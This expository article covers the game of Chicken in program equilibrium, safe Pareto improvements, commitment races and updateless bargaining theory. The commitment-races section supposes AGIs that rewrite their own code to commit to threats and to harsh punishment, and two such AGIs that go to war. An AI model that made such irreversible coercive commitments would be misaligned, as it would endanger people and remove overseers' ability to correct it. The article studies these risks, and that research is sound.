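No other pair made up of CarefulBots and BoldBots is in equilibrium either. In each pair, at least one player gets 1 or less and could get 4 by switching to NerveBot. NerveBot and CarefulBot are in equilibrium, however, because NerveBot's player already gets the highest possible payoff and nobody can get more than 1 against NerveBot. This is the familiar equilibrium in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves.

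CarefulBot is vulnerable because it swerves whenever it finds no proof, even against an opponent that is certain to go straight. To keep both players' payoffs at 3, a program would have to go straight against opponents who do not swerve, even though both would then crash.

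## Can programs that read each other avoid both the crash and exploitation?

A driver who throws away the steering wheel goes straight whatever the opponent does. A program that reads its opponent's source code can instead make a conditional commitment, such as swerving only if the opponent swerves too. Two programs with this rule can both get a payoff of 3, and a player who submits NerveBot to exploit one of them causes a crash.

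### Program equilibrium

In a program game, each player submits a program without seeing the other player's. Each program then receives the other's source code and chooses an action for its player. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different one.

The term "program equilibrium" comes from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The equivalent program for Chicken swerves if the texts are identical and otherwise goes straight.

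If both players submit this program, both swerve and get 3. A player who submits anything else faces an opponent that goes straight, so gets at most 1. Mutual swerving is therefore a program equilibrium, although it is not an equilibrium between ordinary drivers.

This equilibrium is fragile because, as Barasz and colleagues point out, two such programs will defect against each other if they are written slightly differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players then get the same outcome they would have had without the programs, but in Chicken they crash. An extra space in one player's file can therefore reduce both payoffs from 3 to 0.

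The rules must also cover programs that never stop running. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) either excludes them or assigns them a default action, such as defecting. In Chicken, if the default is to go straight, a program that loops forever is equivalent to NerveBot.

### FairBot in Chicken

FairBot looks at what the opponent will do instead of comparing texts. In Chicken, it swerves if PA proves that the opponent will swerve against it, and otherwise goes straight.

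Two FairBots both swerve, for the same reason that they cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. PA can prove from their source code that if it proves that both swerve, then both do, so by Löb's theorem it proves that both swerve. Barasz and colleagues show that this works even if the two programs are written in different languages.

Neither player can gain by submitting a different program. As long as PA proves only truths, FairBot never swerves against an opponent that goes straight, so the opponent can't get 4. The next highest payoff is the 3 it already has. The version of FairBot with a limit on proof length, which Duclaux and colleagues call DupocBot (short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), has the same protection.

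The drawback of this protection is that FairBot crashes against NerveBot, because PA can't prove that NerveBot swerves. FairBot also crashes against BoldBot, even though BoldBot would rather swerve than crash. BoldBot swerves only if it proves that FairBot goes straight. If it found such a proof, it would swerve, and PA could prove this from a record of BoldBot's search. FairBot would then find PA's proof and swerve too, so BoldBot would have proved something false. BoldBot therefore finds no proof, and both programs go straight.

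Although FairBot is designed to be fair, similar reasoning shows that it exploits the cautious CarefulBot. If FairBot proved that CarefulBot swerves, FairBot would swerve as well. CarefulBot would then prove this and go straight, so FairBot's proof would be false. Neither program therefore finds a proof, so FairBot goes straight and gets 4, while CarefulBot swerves and gets 1.

Another weakness is that FairBot gives its opponents no reason to protect themselves from exploitation. It swerves against SwerveBot, so a player who expects to meet FairBot can submit SwerveBot and still get 3. SwerveBot also avoids a crash if the opponent turns out to be NerveBot. But once players submit SwerveBot, others can again gain by submitting NerveBot.

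Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot not to cooperate with programs that cooperate unconditionally. In Chicken, it would swerve only if PA proves that the opponent swerves against PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that the opponent goes straight against NerveBot, causing a crash. PrudentBot and its opponent both swerve when the opponent is FairBot or another PrudentBot. Against SwerveBot, PrudentBot goes straight, so SwerveBot now gets 1.

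| Opponent | FairBot's payoff, opponent's payoff | PrudentBot's payoff, opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| SwerveBot | 3, 3 | 4, 1 |
| CarefulBot | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| BoldBot with PA | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| NerveBot | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

PrudentBot is a better choice than SwerveBot only if few enough opponents submit NerveBot. Suppose a fraction *n* of opponents submit NerveBot and the rest submit PrudentBot. PrudentBot then earns 3(1 − *n*) on average, while SwerveBot always earns 1, so PrudentBot is better if *n* is below 2/3. If a crash instead gives each player −10, PrudentBot earns 3 − 13*n* on average, and *n* must be below 2/13, or about 15 per cent.

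All these programs need to see their opponent's code. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more information allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. If the programs learn nothing, the players are effectively playing the original game, and in Chicken mutual swerving is then no longer an equilibrium.

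### The folk theorem

Mutual swerving is one of many program equilibria in Chicken. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players can reach by randomising independently, provided that each gets at least its threat point. A player's threat point is the most it can get when its opponent tries to minimise its payoff. In the standard game this is 1, the payoff that swerving guarantees. Economists call a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria a folk theorem.

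The proof generalises the program that compares texts. Both players submit the same program, which contains instructions for each of them. If the texts match, each carries out its part. If they don't, the program holds the other player to its threat point, which in Chicken it does by going straight. Since a player who deviates gets at most 1, any outcome that gives both players at least 1 can be an equilibrium.

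Some of these equilibria are very bad for both players. Suppose the shared program makes each player swerve about 22 per cent of the time. The players then crash in about 61 per cent of their meetings and average a payoff of 1 each. Neither can gain by changing its program, because the other would respond by always going straight.

Players who randomise independently cannot take turns winning without sometimes crashing. In 2010, Kalai and colleagues published a model of commitment games, where players choose devices that can respond to each other's devices. The devices can be software, but Duclaux and colleagues also mention company bylaws and government constitutions. According to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Kalai and colleagues proved a folk theorem for correlated play, in which players can coordinate their random choices. In Chicken, they could toss a coin to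 decide who swerves, which gives each the same 2.5 as the traffic light. The same paper extends the result to arbitrary programs by reducing a player's payoff according to how long its program runs.

### Programs that insist on different outcomes

The folk theorem doesn't help the players choose an equilibrium. Suppose Row's program enforces payoffs of 4 for Row and 1 for Column, and Column's program enforces the reverse. Each program is part of an equilibrium, but the other's text doesn't match the text it checks for, so both go straight and crash.

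The programs can crash even if both players choose sensibly. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two assistants schedule a meeting. A similar example in Chicken uses a program that swerves against NerveBot but goes straight against everything else. This program looks attractive because it avoids a crash with NerveBot and beats any program that gives way. If Row expects Column to submit it, Row's best choice is NerveBot, which would get 4. If Column also expects Row to submit it, Column submits NerveBot too, and they crash.

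Each player has made the best choice given its beliefs, but both players' beliefs are wrong. Reading the code doesn't correct the mistake, because the players have already submitted programs that ignore what they read. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency may even make aggressive commitments more attractive by making them more credible.

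If the players negotiate before submitting their programs, they may fail to agree even on a fair coin toss, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. If Row thinks Column will swerve with probability *p*, Row expects 4*p* from going straight. Row will therefore reject the coin toss, worth 2.5, if *p* is above 5/8, and will reject mutual swerving, worth 3, if *p* is above 3/4. If both players are confident enough to reject mutual swerving, no agreement will look worthwhile to both. A player who isn't confident may still pretend to be in order to get a better deal.

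### Simulating the opponent

FairBot needs a proof of what its opponent will do, which may be impossible to find if the opponent is a large neural network. Running the opponent's program seems easier, but if each program begins by simulating the other, neither simulation ever ends.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) avoids the endless loop by adding randomness. In Chicken, his program would swerve immediately with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise, it would simulate the opponent playing against it and copy the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, they run an average of 19 simulations before one swerves immediately. Each program in the chain then copies the one it simulated, so both players swerve.

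This resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. NerveBot earns only 0.2 on average against Oesterheld's program, because it wins 5 per cent of the time and otherwise crashes. An opponent that goes straight only occasionally also gets less than the 3 it would get from mutual swerving, so mutual swerving is an equilibrium. Unlike the program that compares texts, Oesterheld's program responds identically to any two opponents that behave alike.

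The original program may never finish running against more than one opponent. If it simulates two opponents, each of them may simulate two more, and so on. It also observes only one earlier move, which limits the strategies it can use. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) addresses both problems. Its program draws a random number to decide how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already taken place, then simulates all the players in those rounds and responds to the full history. Each simulation starts from an earlier round, so the process must reach the first round and stop. The program also stores results to avoid running the same simulation repeatedly.

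If all the programs have access to the same random numbers, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its threat point. In Chicken, these include the payoffs from mutual swerving and from the coin toss worth 2.5 to each player. The theorem doesn't cover (4, 1) because Column gets exactly its threat point, but that outcome is already an ordinary equilibrium.

Cooper and colleagues found that simulation-based programs without shared random numbers cannot sustain every outcome the folk theorem allows, because a program can deviate at random. If a program goes straight one time in eight, and behaves consistently across all the simulations of it, an opponent can detect and punish this at most one time in eight. The two programs randomise separately, so when the opponent does punish, the program is usually swerving.

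In the standard game, this deviation earns at most 2.84 if the opponent punishes as often as it can, so mutual swerving survives. But suppose that a player who goes straight against a swerver gets 6 instead of 4. The same deviation then earns:

(49/64 × 3) + (7/64 × 6) + (7/64 × 1) + (1/64 × 0) ≈ 3.06

This is more than the payoff of 3 from always swerving, so simulation cannot sustain mutual swerving in that game. A program that compares texts can still sustain it, because it punishes any change in the code, whether or not behaviour changes. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which equilibria are possible for simulation-based programs in general.

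### Taking turns without a shared coin

Proof-based programs have another way to coordinate random choices. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows that players can achieve any joint distribution of actions even if they choose their agents independently. The first player picks an agent at random, and the others submit agents that identify it and act accordingly.

In Chicken, Row can choose between NerveBot and SwerveBot with equal probability while Column submits CarefulBot, which swerves against NerveBot and goes straight against SwerveBot. Each player then wins half the time and they never crash, even without sharing a coin flip. For more complicated arrangements, the first player's agent can encode instructions in what it would do in the low-numbered imaginary worlds where some proof systems are inconsistent. The other agents can read these instructions, which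 don't affect the first agent's real action.

This arrangement is not an equilibrium, because Row would do better to submit NerveBot every time. The post examines a similar difficulty in a modified Prisoner's Dilemma, where the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is so high that the players would rather take turns exploiting each other than always cooperate. It constructs an equilibrium in which each player has an even chance of exploiting the other, but there is no upper limit on the complexity of the agents the players might use.

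Complexity here means how many layers of simpler agents an agent uses to test its opponent. To see why no limit on complexity works, suppose one player has a most complex agent. To get a higher payoff than mutual cooperation gives, that agent must exploit one of the opponent's agents. The opponent could then replace the exploited agent with a more complex one that recognises the exploiter and defects against it, but behaves almost as before against everything else. The opponent would gain from this change, so the original arrangement was not an equilibrium.

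Letting the agents themselves randomise doesn't remove this problem in the modified Prisoner's Dilemma. The post's author had hoped that efficient equilibria would show modal agents to be a good general model of coordination, and was unsure how to interpret equilibria that require unlimited complexity. In the standard game of Chicken, mutual swerving pays 3 each and taking turns pays only 2.5, so two FairBots can reach the best total payoff without this complexity.

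### Making the crash less harmful

Players who can't agree on who should win may still agree to make a crash less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement changes a game so that every player does at least as well as it would have in the original game, however that game would have turned out. The players don't need to predict who would have won.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, illustrate this with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country sends a delegate to decide whether to demand the desert or give way. If both sides are armed, the payoffs form a game of Chicken:

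| | Bobbesia gives way | Bobbesia demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland gives way** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Aliceland demands** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |

The countries could also leave their armies at home. The payoffs would then be the same, except that each would get 1 if both demanded the desert, because there would be no war. But an armed country can invade an unarmed one, which gives the invader 5 and the other country −5. So each country does better by arming, whatever the other does.

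To avoid a war, the countries give their delegates new instructions. Neither delegate may use the army, and each must treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it had the payoff of a war, −3. The delegates face the same payoff table as before, so they should make the same choices. If Aliceland would have won the desert in the original game, it still wins it. If the countries would have gone to war, their delegates now make incompatible demands without an army, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3.

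In the mixed equilibrium of the original game, each country demands the desert a quarter of the time. They go to war one time in 16, and each gets an average payoff of 0.75. Under the new instructions, the same choices give each country an average payoff of 1.

The delegates must treat the harmless clash as a war because they would otherwise demand the desert every time, and each country would always get 1. A country that expected to get 2 in the original game would then have good reason to reject the plan.

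The improvement depends on several conditions:

- The delegates never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and removing such actions doesn't change how they play.
- They play two games in the same way if the games have the same structure. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that this may fail if the names or context of the actions matter, as in Schelling's work on focal points.
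- The delegates can't make further commitments of their own.
- Each country's instructions are visible, binding and conditional on the other country giving matching instructions. Otherwise, one could send its army while the other stayed unarmed.

Programs can meet the last condition by reading each other. A country's program could tell its delegate to play the new game if the other country's program is analogous, and to demand the desert with an army if it isn't. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any safe Pareto improvement can be a program equilibrium if the original way of playing gives each player at least its threat point.

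Sometimes one player can make such a change alone. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) considers an AI agent that someone may threaten while it acts on its owner's behalf. Its designers give it a surrogate goal, which makes it care as much about preventing some substitute event as about preventing the harm its owner fears. If the threatener targets the surrogate goal instead, the agent responds in the same way, but carrying out the threat does less damage to the owner. Unlike a commitment never to give in, this doesn't make the threatener worse off. It works only if the threatener believes the agent has the surrogate goal.

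### When players keep their real payoffs

Sauerberg and Oesterheld study a method in which the players commit to what they will really do after each combination of "tokens", then play a "token game" by writing down tokens that have no effect in themselves. This method doesn't require anyone to pretend that a harmless outcome is harmful. If every real payoff in the token game is a rescaled and higher version of the original, the players should choose tokens the same way they would have chosen actions.

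This method cannot improve the standard game of Chicken. At the outcomes 4,1 and 1,4, neither player's payoff can rise without reducing the other's. A rescaling that leaves both 4 and 1 unchanged also leaves every other payoff unchanged, including the 0 for a crash. Payments between the players don't help either, because mutual swerving already has the highest total payoff.

The method can work if the players have another way to create value. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, a crash costs each player 9, mutual swerving pays 3 each, and a lone swerver gets 1 while the opponent gets 5. Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose this alone, since swerving always pays more. But the players can agree to use the concession and share the 8 through payments:

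| Outcome | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes straight, Player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 goes straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. If both players choose the token for going straight, they randomise, crashing for real with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerving. That risk keeps the threat in proportion to the other payoffs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show that players can find such improvements in almost any game whose total payoff varies, if they can sell an outsider a contract whose payout depends on the token outcome.

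### Renegotiating a crash

DiGiovanni and colleagues consider players who do have beliefs about which programs their opponents will submit. The programs first work out what would happen without renegotiation. If that outcome is inefficient, such as a crash, and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they play as they would have by default.

A player loses nothing by adding this procedure unless opponents punish the addition. But the two programs may propose different replacements for the crash. If Row's program proposes 4,1 and Column's proposes 1,4, the players are back in the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an efficient outcome from the overlap.

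They show that players then have reason to accept at least a modest compromise, which gives each player the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, two assistants who demand different times can settle for a third time that neither prefers, instead of missing the meeting. In Chicken, that payoff is 1 for each player, and the programs could reach it by replacing a certain crash with a lottery in which both players swerve a third of the time and crash otherwise.

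The guarantee doesn't prevent exploitation, because an outcome of 4,1 is already efficient and the programs don't change it. The method also can't guarantee more than this minimum, because players with some beliefs would reject anything more generous.

The assumption about punishment is especially important in Chicken, because a milder crash could encourage players to go straight. If opponents knew that every crash would instead pay each player 1, going straight would pay 4 against a swerver and 1 against a player who also goes straight, while swerving would pay 3 and 1. Both players would then go straight and get 1 each, which is less than the average of 2 in the original mixed equilibrium. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an opponent that does not renegotiate treats a renegotiating program exactly as it would treat the same program without renegotiation.

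## What happens when both sides race to commit first?

In a program game, both players submit their programs at a fixed moment, but in other settings an agent must also decide when to stop thinking and commit. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that leaving this choice to agents is dangerous, because an agent can gain by committing before it learns what others have committed to. If several agents reason this way, they enter a commitment race.

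### How the race starts

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such an agent ignores how its options came about, even if another agent deliberately removed the better ones. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect.

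If both drivers in Chicken are agents of this kind, a driver who learns of the other's commitment before making its own will swerve. Each therefore has a reason to commit before it learns more, and they crash if both do so.

The drivers with removable steering wheels faced a similar problem, and the option to commit reduced their expected payoffs from 2 to 4/3. Unlike those drivers, agents in a commitment race may commit before they understand the game.

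Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent can fail to foresee the crash and choose a better commitment. The agent sees some value in further thought, but the advantage of being first makes it stop thinking too early. He compares the race to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either taking a growing pot of money or passing it to the other. Both would gain if they kept passing, but each does better by taking the pot just before the other would.

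Even a commitment against exploitation can lead to disaster. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences, AI systems that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Each thinks about game theory for a while and then rewrites itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily. But they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. When they meet many years later, each considers the other a bully, and they go to war.

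People seldom make such destructive threats, but they also find it hard to commit to carrying them out. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat would have been much more serious if she could have committed to it. An AGI could commit to a threat by changing its code, and others might be able to verify the change. It might also be harder to retaliate against than a person, and have less reason to care about its reputation.

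Kokotajlo wasn't certain in 2019 that commitment races were a big problem. In a note added in September 2020, he called them one of the most important things to think about.

### Why "first" does not mean earliest by the clock

The outcome depends on whether each agent learns about the other before or after making its own decisions. An agent of the kind Kokotajlo describes gives way to any commitment it knows about when it decides, no matter when the other agent makes that commitment.

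Suppose two drivers, Row and Column, will meet on Saturday. On Monday, Column commits to going straight. On Friday, Row does the same, without having heard or guessed what Column did. They crash, so committing four days earlier gives Column no advantage.

Suppose that Column simulates Row on Sunday, before committing to anything, and foresees what Row will do on Friday. If Column makes the best response, it gives way to a commitment that Row has not yet made. The human who demands $9 from a powerful predictor is first in the same sense, because the predictor foresees the demand before choosing its own number, even if it does so long before the human writes the demand down.

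An agent can also learn about an opponent just by thinking. Soto, who had doubted that choosing a policy early could protect an agent in general, describes a player who starts to wonder what the opponent will do. The player realises that thinking further might reveal that the opponent will go straight, so the player immediately commits to going straight to avoid finding out.

One commenter on Kokotajlo's post proposed that both drivers could wear blindfolds, so that neither would have a reason to throw away the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that refusing to look is a kind of commitment, since a driver without new information can act only on existing beliefs. If two blindfolded drivers each believe the other will swerve, both still drive straight and crash.

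A 2009 forum discussion includes an argument that could slow the race. If an agent decides to think less so that it can commit sooner, similar opponents may decide the same, and it will then gain nothing by hurrying. This gives an agent a reason to slow down only if it believes its opponents reason as it does.

### Does updatelessness remove the fear of information?

An updateless agent does not have to give way just because it has learned of its opponent's commitment. Kokotajlo likens becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. He therefore thinks agents have a strong incentive to become updateless as soon as possible, which may be before they know enough to do it well.

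Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised a related theory called timeless decision theory, rejects the idea that updateless agents would have reason to avoid learning things. He thinks such an agent responds to each new fact in the way its past self would have wanted. If refusing to swerve was part of the best policy, the agent can learn that its opponent has committed to going straight and still refuse.

Soto agreed that an updateless agent can safely learn new facts, but he argued that it must still choose which facts its actions may depend on. If its action depends on what the opponent does, the opponent may exploit this, but otherwise the agent may crash into an opponent that will never swerve. The agent must make this choice using its initial beliefs, which may be wrong.

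Suppose that an agent assigns probability *h* to its opponent going straight whatever happens. Otherwise, it expects the opponent to foresee its policy and make the best response. The agent compares two policies:

- Always going straight: 4(1 − *h*) + 0 × *h* = 4(1 − *h*)
- Swerving if the opponent goes straight: 1, because either kind of opponent will then go straight

Always going straight looks better if *h* is below 3/4. Suppose two such agents meet, each starting with an *h* of 1/5. Each expects a payoff of 3.2 from always going straight, so both adopt that policy and crash. Each overestimated how likely the other was to adapt, but neither avoided information or broke the rules of its decision theory.

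DiGiovanni (2023) makes the same point in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. If two updateless agents each refuse to let their choice depend on the other's, they are in effect playing an ordinary, simultaneous game of Chicken. Each has a reason to go straight if it expects the other to swerve, and nothing guarantees that their expectations are compatible.

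A commenter on a post by Soto suggested a compromise, in which an agent is updateless about what it observes but accepts whatever it calculates. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. But any opponent whose action it can work out could exploit it, as happens to the proof-based agent that calculates that a human will write 9 and therefore writes 1. The commenter was willing to accept some losses of this kind. Soto doubted that all other agents would give up the chance to exploit such an agent.

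Greater intelligence may not prevent commitment races either. Soto points out that a better Go player can beat a human more easily, but not a copy of itself. Likewise, more capable bargainers can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more for themselves. He thought it less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligences could easily reach efficient agreements without falling into commitment races.

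Competition might eventually remove the most reckless agents. An agent that always goes straight wins a lot against opponents that give way and loses heavily against the rest. But Soto notes that an agent that always makes the best response may lose most of its resources to exploiters, so it's unclear which kind would last longer.

### Reconsidering a commitment after an unforeseen discovery

An agent may make a bad commitment because an important possibility never occurred to it. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that such an agent should revise its starting beliefs to what they ought to have been if it had known that the possibility existed. It should then judge its commitment again using those beliefs. In ordinary updating, the agent would instead take the new fact as given and do whatever now looks best.

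In one example, a predictor simulates the agent's policy and then moves first in a game of Chicken. A "Normal" predictor makes the best response to that policy, while a "Crazy" one always goes straight. The agent has never thought of Crazy predictors, so it expects any predictor to foresee its commitment to going straight and swerve. It makes that commitment, then sees the predictor go straight.

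An ordinary updateless agent would keep its commitment and crash, while an agent that makes the best response would swerve. An open-minded agent considers what probability it should have assigned to a Crazy predictor at the outset. With the standard payoffs, the calculation is the same as for *h*, so it swerves only if that probability is above 3/4. If the payoff for a crash is −10, always going straight is worth 4 − 14*h*, and the agent swerves if the probability is above 3/14, or about 21 per cent. If the probability is lower, it goes straight even though it now knows that it will crash.

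One critic objected that any way of revoking a commitment makes it less valuable. If a Normal predictor foresees that the agent will change its mind and swerve, it can go straight and win. The authors conceded that their agent can be exploited this way, but argued that its policy is still the best one according to the beliefs it should have had, and that an agent with limited awareness should want to defer to a better-informed version of itself.

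DiGiovanni thinks this approach could prevent commitments that overlook something simple, such as another reasonable standard of fairness. Two well-informed agents could still both go straight, each expecting the other to give way.

### Giving way just often enough

Yudkowsky argues that sensible agents have no reason to enter the race. Suppose one player demands $6 out of $10 and threatens to leave both with nothing if refused. If the other thinks $5 is fair, it should give in with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so it would have done better to ask for $5. Committing to the demand earlier doesn't help, because the response depends only on the size of the demand.

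The same method works for larger demands. To make a demand of *d* dollars unprofitable, the player accepts it with a probability just below 5/*d*. The refusal rates match those that would deter a human from demanding more than $5 from a machine. At the exact threshold, the expected payoffs are:

| Demand | Probability of accepting | Demander's expected payoff | Other player's expected payoff | Other player's payoff from always accepting |
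|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 5/6 | $5 | $3.33 | $4 |
| $7 | 5/7 | $5 | $2.14 | $3 |
| $8 | 5/8 | $5 | $1.25 | $2 |
| $9 | 5/9 | $5 | $0.56 | $1 |

In Chicken, a player can treat the payoff of 3 from mutual swerving as the fair outcome. If the opponent has committed to going straight, the player should swerve with a probability just below 3/4. The player then refuses to swerve just over 1/4 of the time, the same rate that lets a predictor deter Row. The opponent expects slightly less than 3, so it would have done better to swerve as well.

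If the payoff from a crash is −10 and the player swerves with probability *p*, an opponent who commits to going straight expects 4*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 10, which is less than 3 if *p* is below 13/14. Because a crash is so bad, the player can make this commitment unprofitable by going straight only slightly more than one time in 14.

Yudkowsky intends these refusals only to ensure that nobody can profit by exaggerating their fair share, not as revenge. In one of his works of fiction, children learn the rule by dividing up sweets. A child whose offer is refused knows that the other child isn't angry, because an unequal offer may be an honest mistake about what is fair.

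He is also suspicious of any argument that the agent with less computing power should get $9. He had felt the same about the claim that two perfectly rational agents must defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and he developed timeless decision theory because he expected such agents to do better.

Kokotajlo largely agreed that rational agents would handle such threats well. An agent that follows Yudkowsky's rule is neither a bully nor a coward in the sense of Kokotajlo's argument, because it sometimes turns down money to avoid rewarding a threat. But he worried that people might build AGIs on standard accounts of rationality, which tell an agent to make the best response. He also worried that an AGI might pick up this habit early and get caught in a race before it had learned to reason better.

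Dai, the originator of updateless decision theory, was less confident that a good solution exists, even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem since 2009 and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. He thought it equally plausible that agents would just try to win the race as cleverly as they could. Yudkowsky replied that he had been describing what a solution should look like and could not derive one from first principles.

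### What the rule costs against an opponent that never responds

Refusing to swerve helps a player only if it influences what opponents do. Against a driver whose steering has jammed, a player who always swerves gets 1, while one who swerves three quarters of the time averages 0.75, or 0.25 less per meeting.

The cost rises as the crash gets worse:

| Payoff from a crash | Probability of swerving | Average payoff | Loss compared with always swerving |
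|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| −10 | 13/14 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| −100 | 103/104 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The player swerves more often as the crash gets worse, which keeps the average loss below 1 however bad the crash is. A player who never swerved would get the full crash payoff every time.

This limit on the loss depends on the crash being equally bad for both sides. Suppose a crash gives the committed opponent 0 but the other player −100. The player must still go straight a quarter of the time to make the commitment unprofitable, which gives it an average payoff of −24.25. Always swerving would give it 1. The rule may therefore be too harmful for a player with much more to lose from a crash than its opponent.

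Otherwise, the rule's value depends on how many opponents respond to incentives. Suppose a fraction *u* of opponents always go straight. The rest swerve if they expect the player to refuse often enough, and otherwise commit to going straight. A player who always swerves gets 1 against every opponent. A player who follows the rule gets 3 against the responsive opponents and the averages above against the others. A player who swerves only when the opponent does also gets 3 against the responsive opponents, but always crashes into those who always go straight.

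| Player's policy | Better than always swerving if a crash pays 0 | Better than always swerving if a crash pays −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Swerves just often enough | *u* is below 89% | *u* is below 72% |
| Never swerves for a committed opponent | *u* is below 67% | *u* is below 15% |

When a player doesn't know which opponents can be deterred, giving way most of the time is much safer than never giving way, especially if a crash would be very harmful.

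The philosopher Derek Parfit considered a more extreme case in 1984. Two people live on a desert island, and one has a bomb that could destroy it. This person always carries out threats, and uses the bomb to force the other to work as a slave. The slave can escape by becoming someone who always ignores threats, as long as the master can see the change and so has no reason to keep making threats. But one day the master forgets this and threatens to explode the bomb unless the slave hands over a coconut. The slave refuses, and the master sets off the bomb, killing them both.

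Parfit thought it was rational for the slave to become someone who ignores threats, but irrational to ignore this threat. An updateless agent would judge the refusal as part of a policy that had been worth adopting. Yudkowsky's rule would make the slave much less likely to refuse, but would still sometimes require the slave to refuse knowing that it would be fatal.

### Disagreement about what is fair

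Yudkowsky's rule doesn't specify which outcome is fair. In standard Chicken, mutual swerving is an obvious choice because it treats both players alike and has the highest total payoff. Real bargainers are rarely in identical positions, so they may have different but equally reasonable views of what is fair.

The two AGIs in Kokotajlo's example might disagree because they use different solutions from bargaining theory. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the players' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

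Suppose two players are dividing $10, but Row can't receive more than $5. The Nash solution gives each player $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Row $3.33 and Column $6.67, which is two thirds of the most each could get. If Row insists on the Nash solution and Column on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, their demands add up to $11.67. If both had committed to punishing any excessive demand severely, they would then punish each other.

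Yudkowsky's rule would do much less damage. Row considers $5 fair for Column, so it accepts a demand for $6.67 just under three quarters of the time. If Row demands $5 instead, Column accepts just under two thirds of the time, since it considers $3.33 fair for Row. But the rule helps little when the disagreement is large. If each player sincerely believes it deserves $9, each will accept the other's demand only about one time in nine.

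DiGiovanni argues that the rule fully solves the problem only under one of two assumptions, and he finds both implausible. One is that nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining will follow the rule. They would have to adopt it without talking to each other, and sharing a decision theory would not guarantee that they do. Two agents with the same theory may describe the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents and found that different methods worked well.

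The other assumption is that the opponent will learn the player's policy and make the best response to it. But a player who follows the rule doesn't make the best response to the opponent's policy, because it doesn't want to be exploited. The opponent may have the same concern and make a large, unconditional demand. It would then see giving up that demand as the same mistake as giving in to a bully.

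Soto added that an opponent who considers $6 its fair share could punish anyone who thinks the opponent deserves only $5. A player who responded to that incentive would change its idea of fairness to suit the opponent. Soto thought this argument, like Yudkowsky's, had some force because both players are trying to shape each other's incentives.

Yudkowsky replied that capable agents would not compete to be one level more sophisticated than each other. He said he would refuse an opponent who tried this and offered him only $1, however sophisticated the opponent was. Soto pointed out that refusing would still cost Yudkowsky the dollar. Soto also saw the wish not to reward such tactics as another idea of fairness, which other superintelligences might not share. Yudkowsky's refusal would deter an opponent who expected it, but it wouldn't help two agents who had already committed to different standards.

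Yudkowsky also suggested a way for players with different standards of fairness to compromise. Each player starts with the outcome it considers fair, then lists alternatives that are worse for both players, but especially for itself. For example, its own payoff might fall from 100 to 98 to 96, while the other player's falls from 100 to 99 to 98. The players settle where their lists meet. They waste some value but avoid a fight, and neither can gain by exaggerating what it considers fair.

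DiGiovanni explains why a player might refuse to take part. In his example, an AI system called Clippy is confident that its opponent, Friendly, will back down from a fight. If Clippy agreed to the procedure, Friendly would no longer have to fear a costly conflict and might demand more, so Clippy does better to refuse. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which may be hard.

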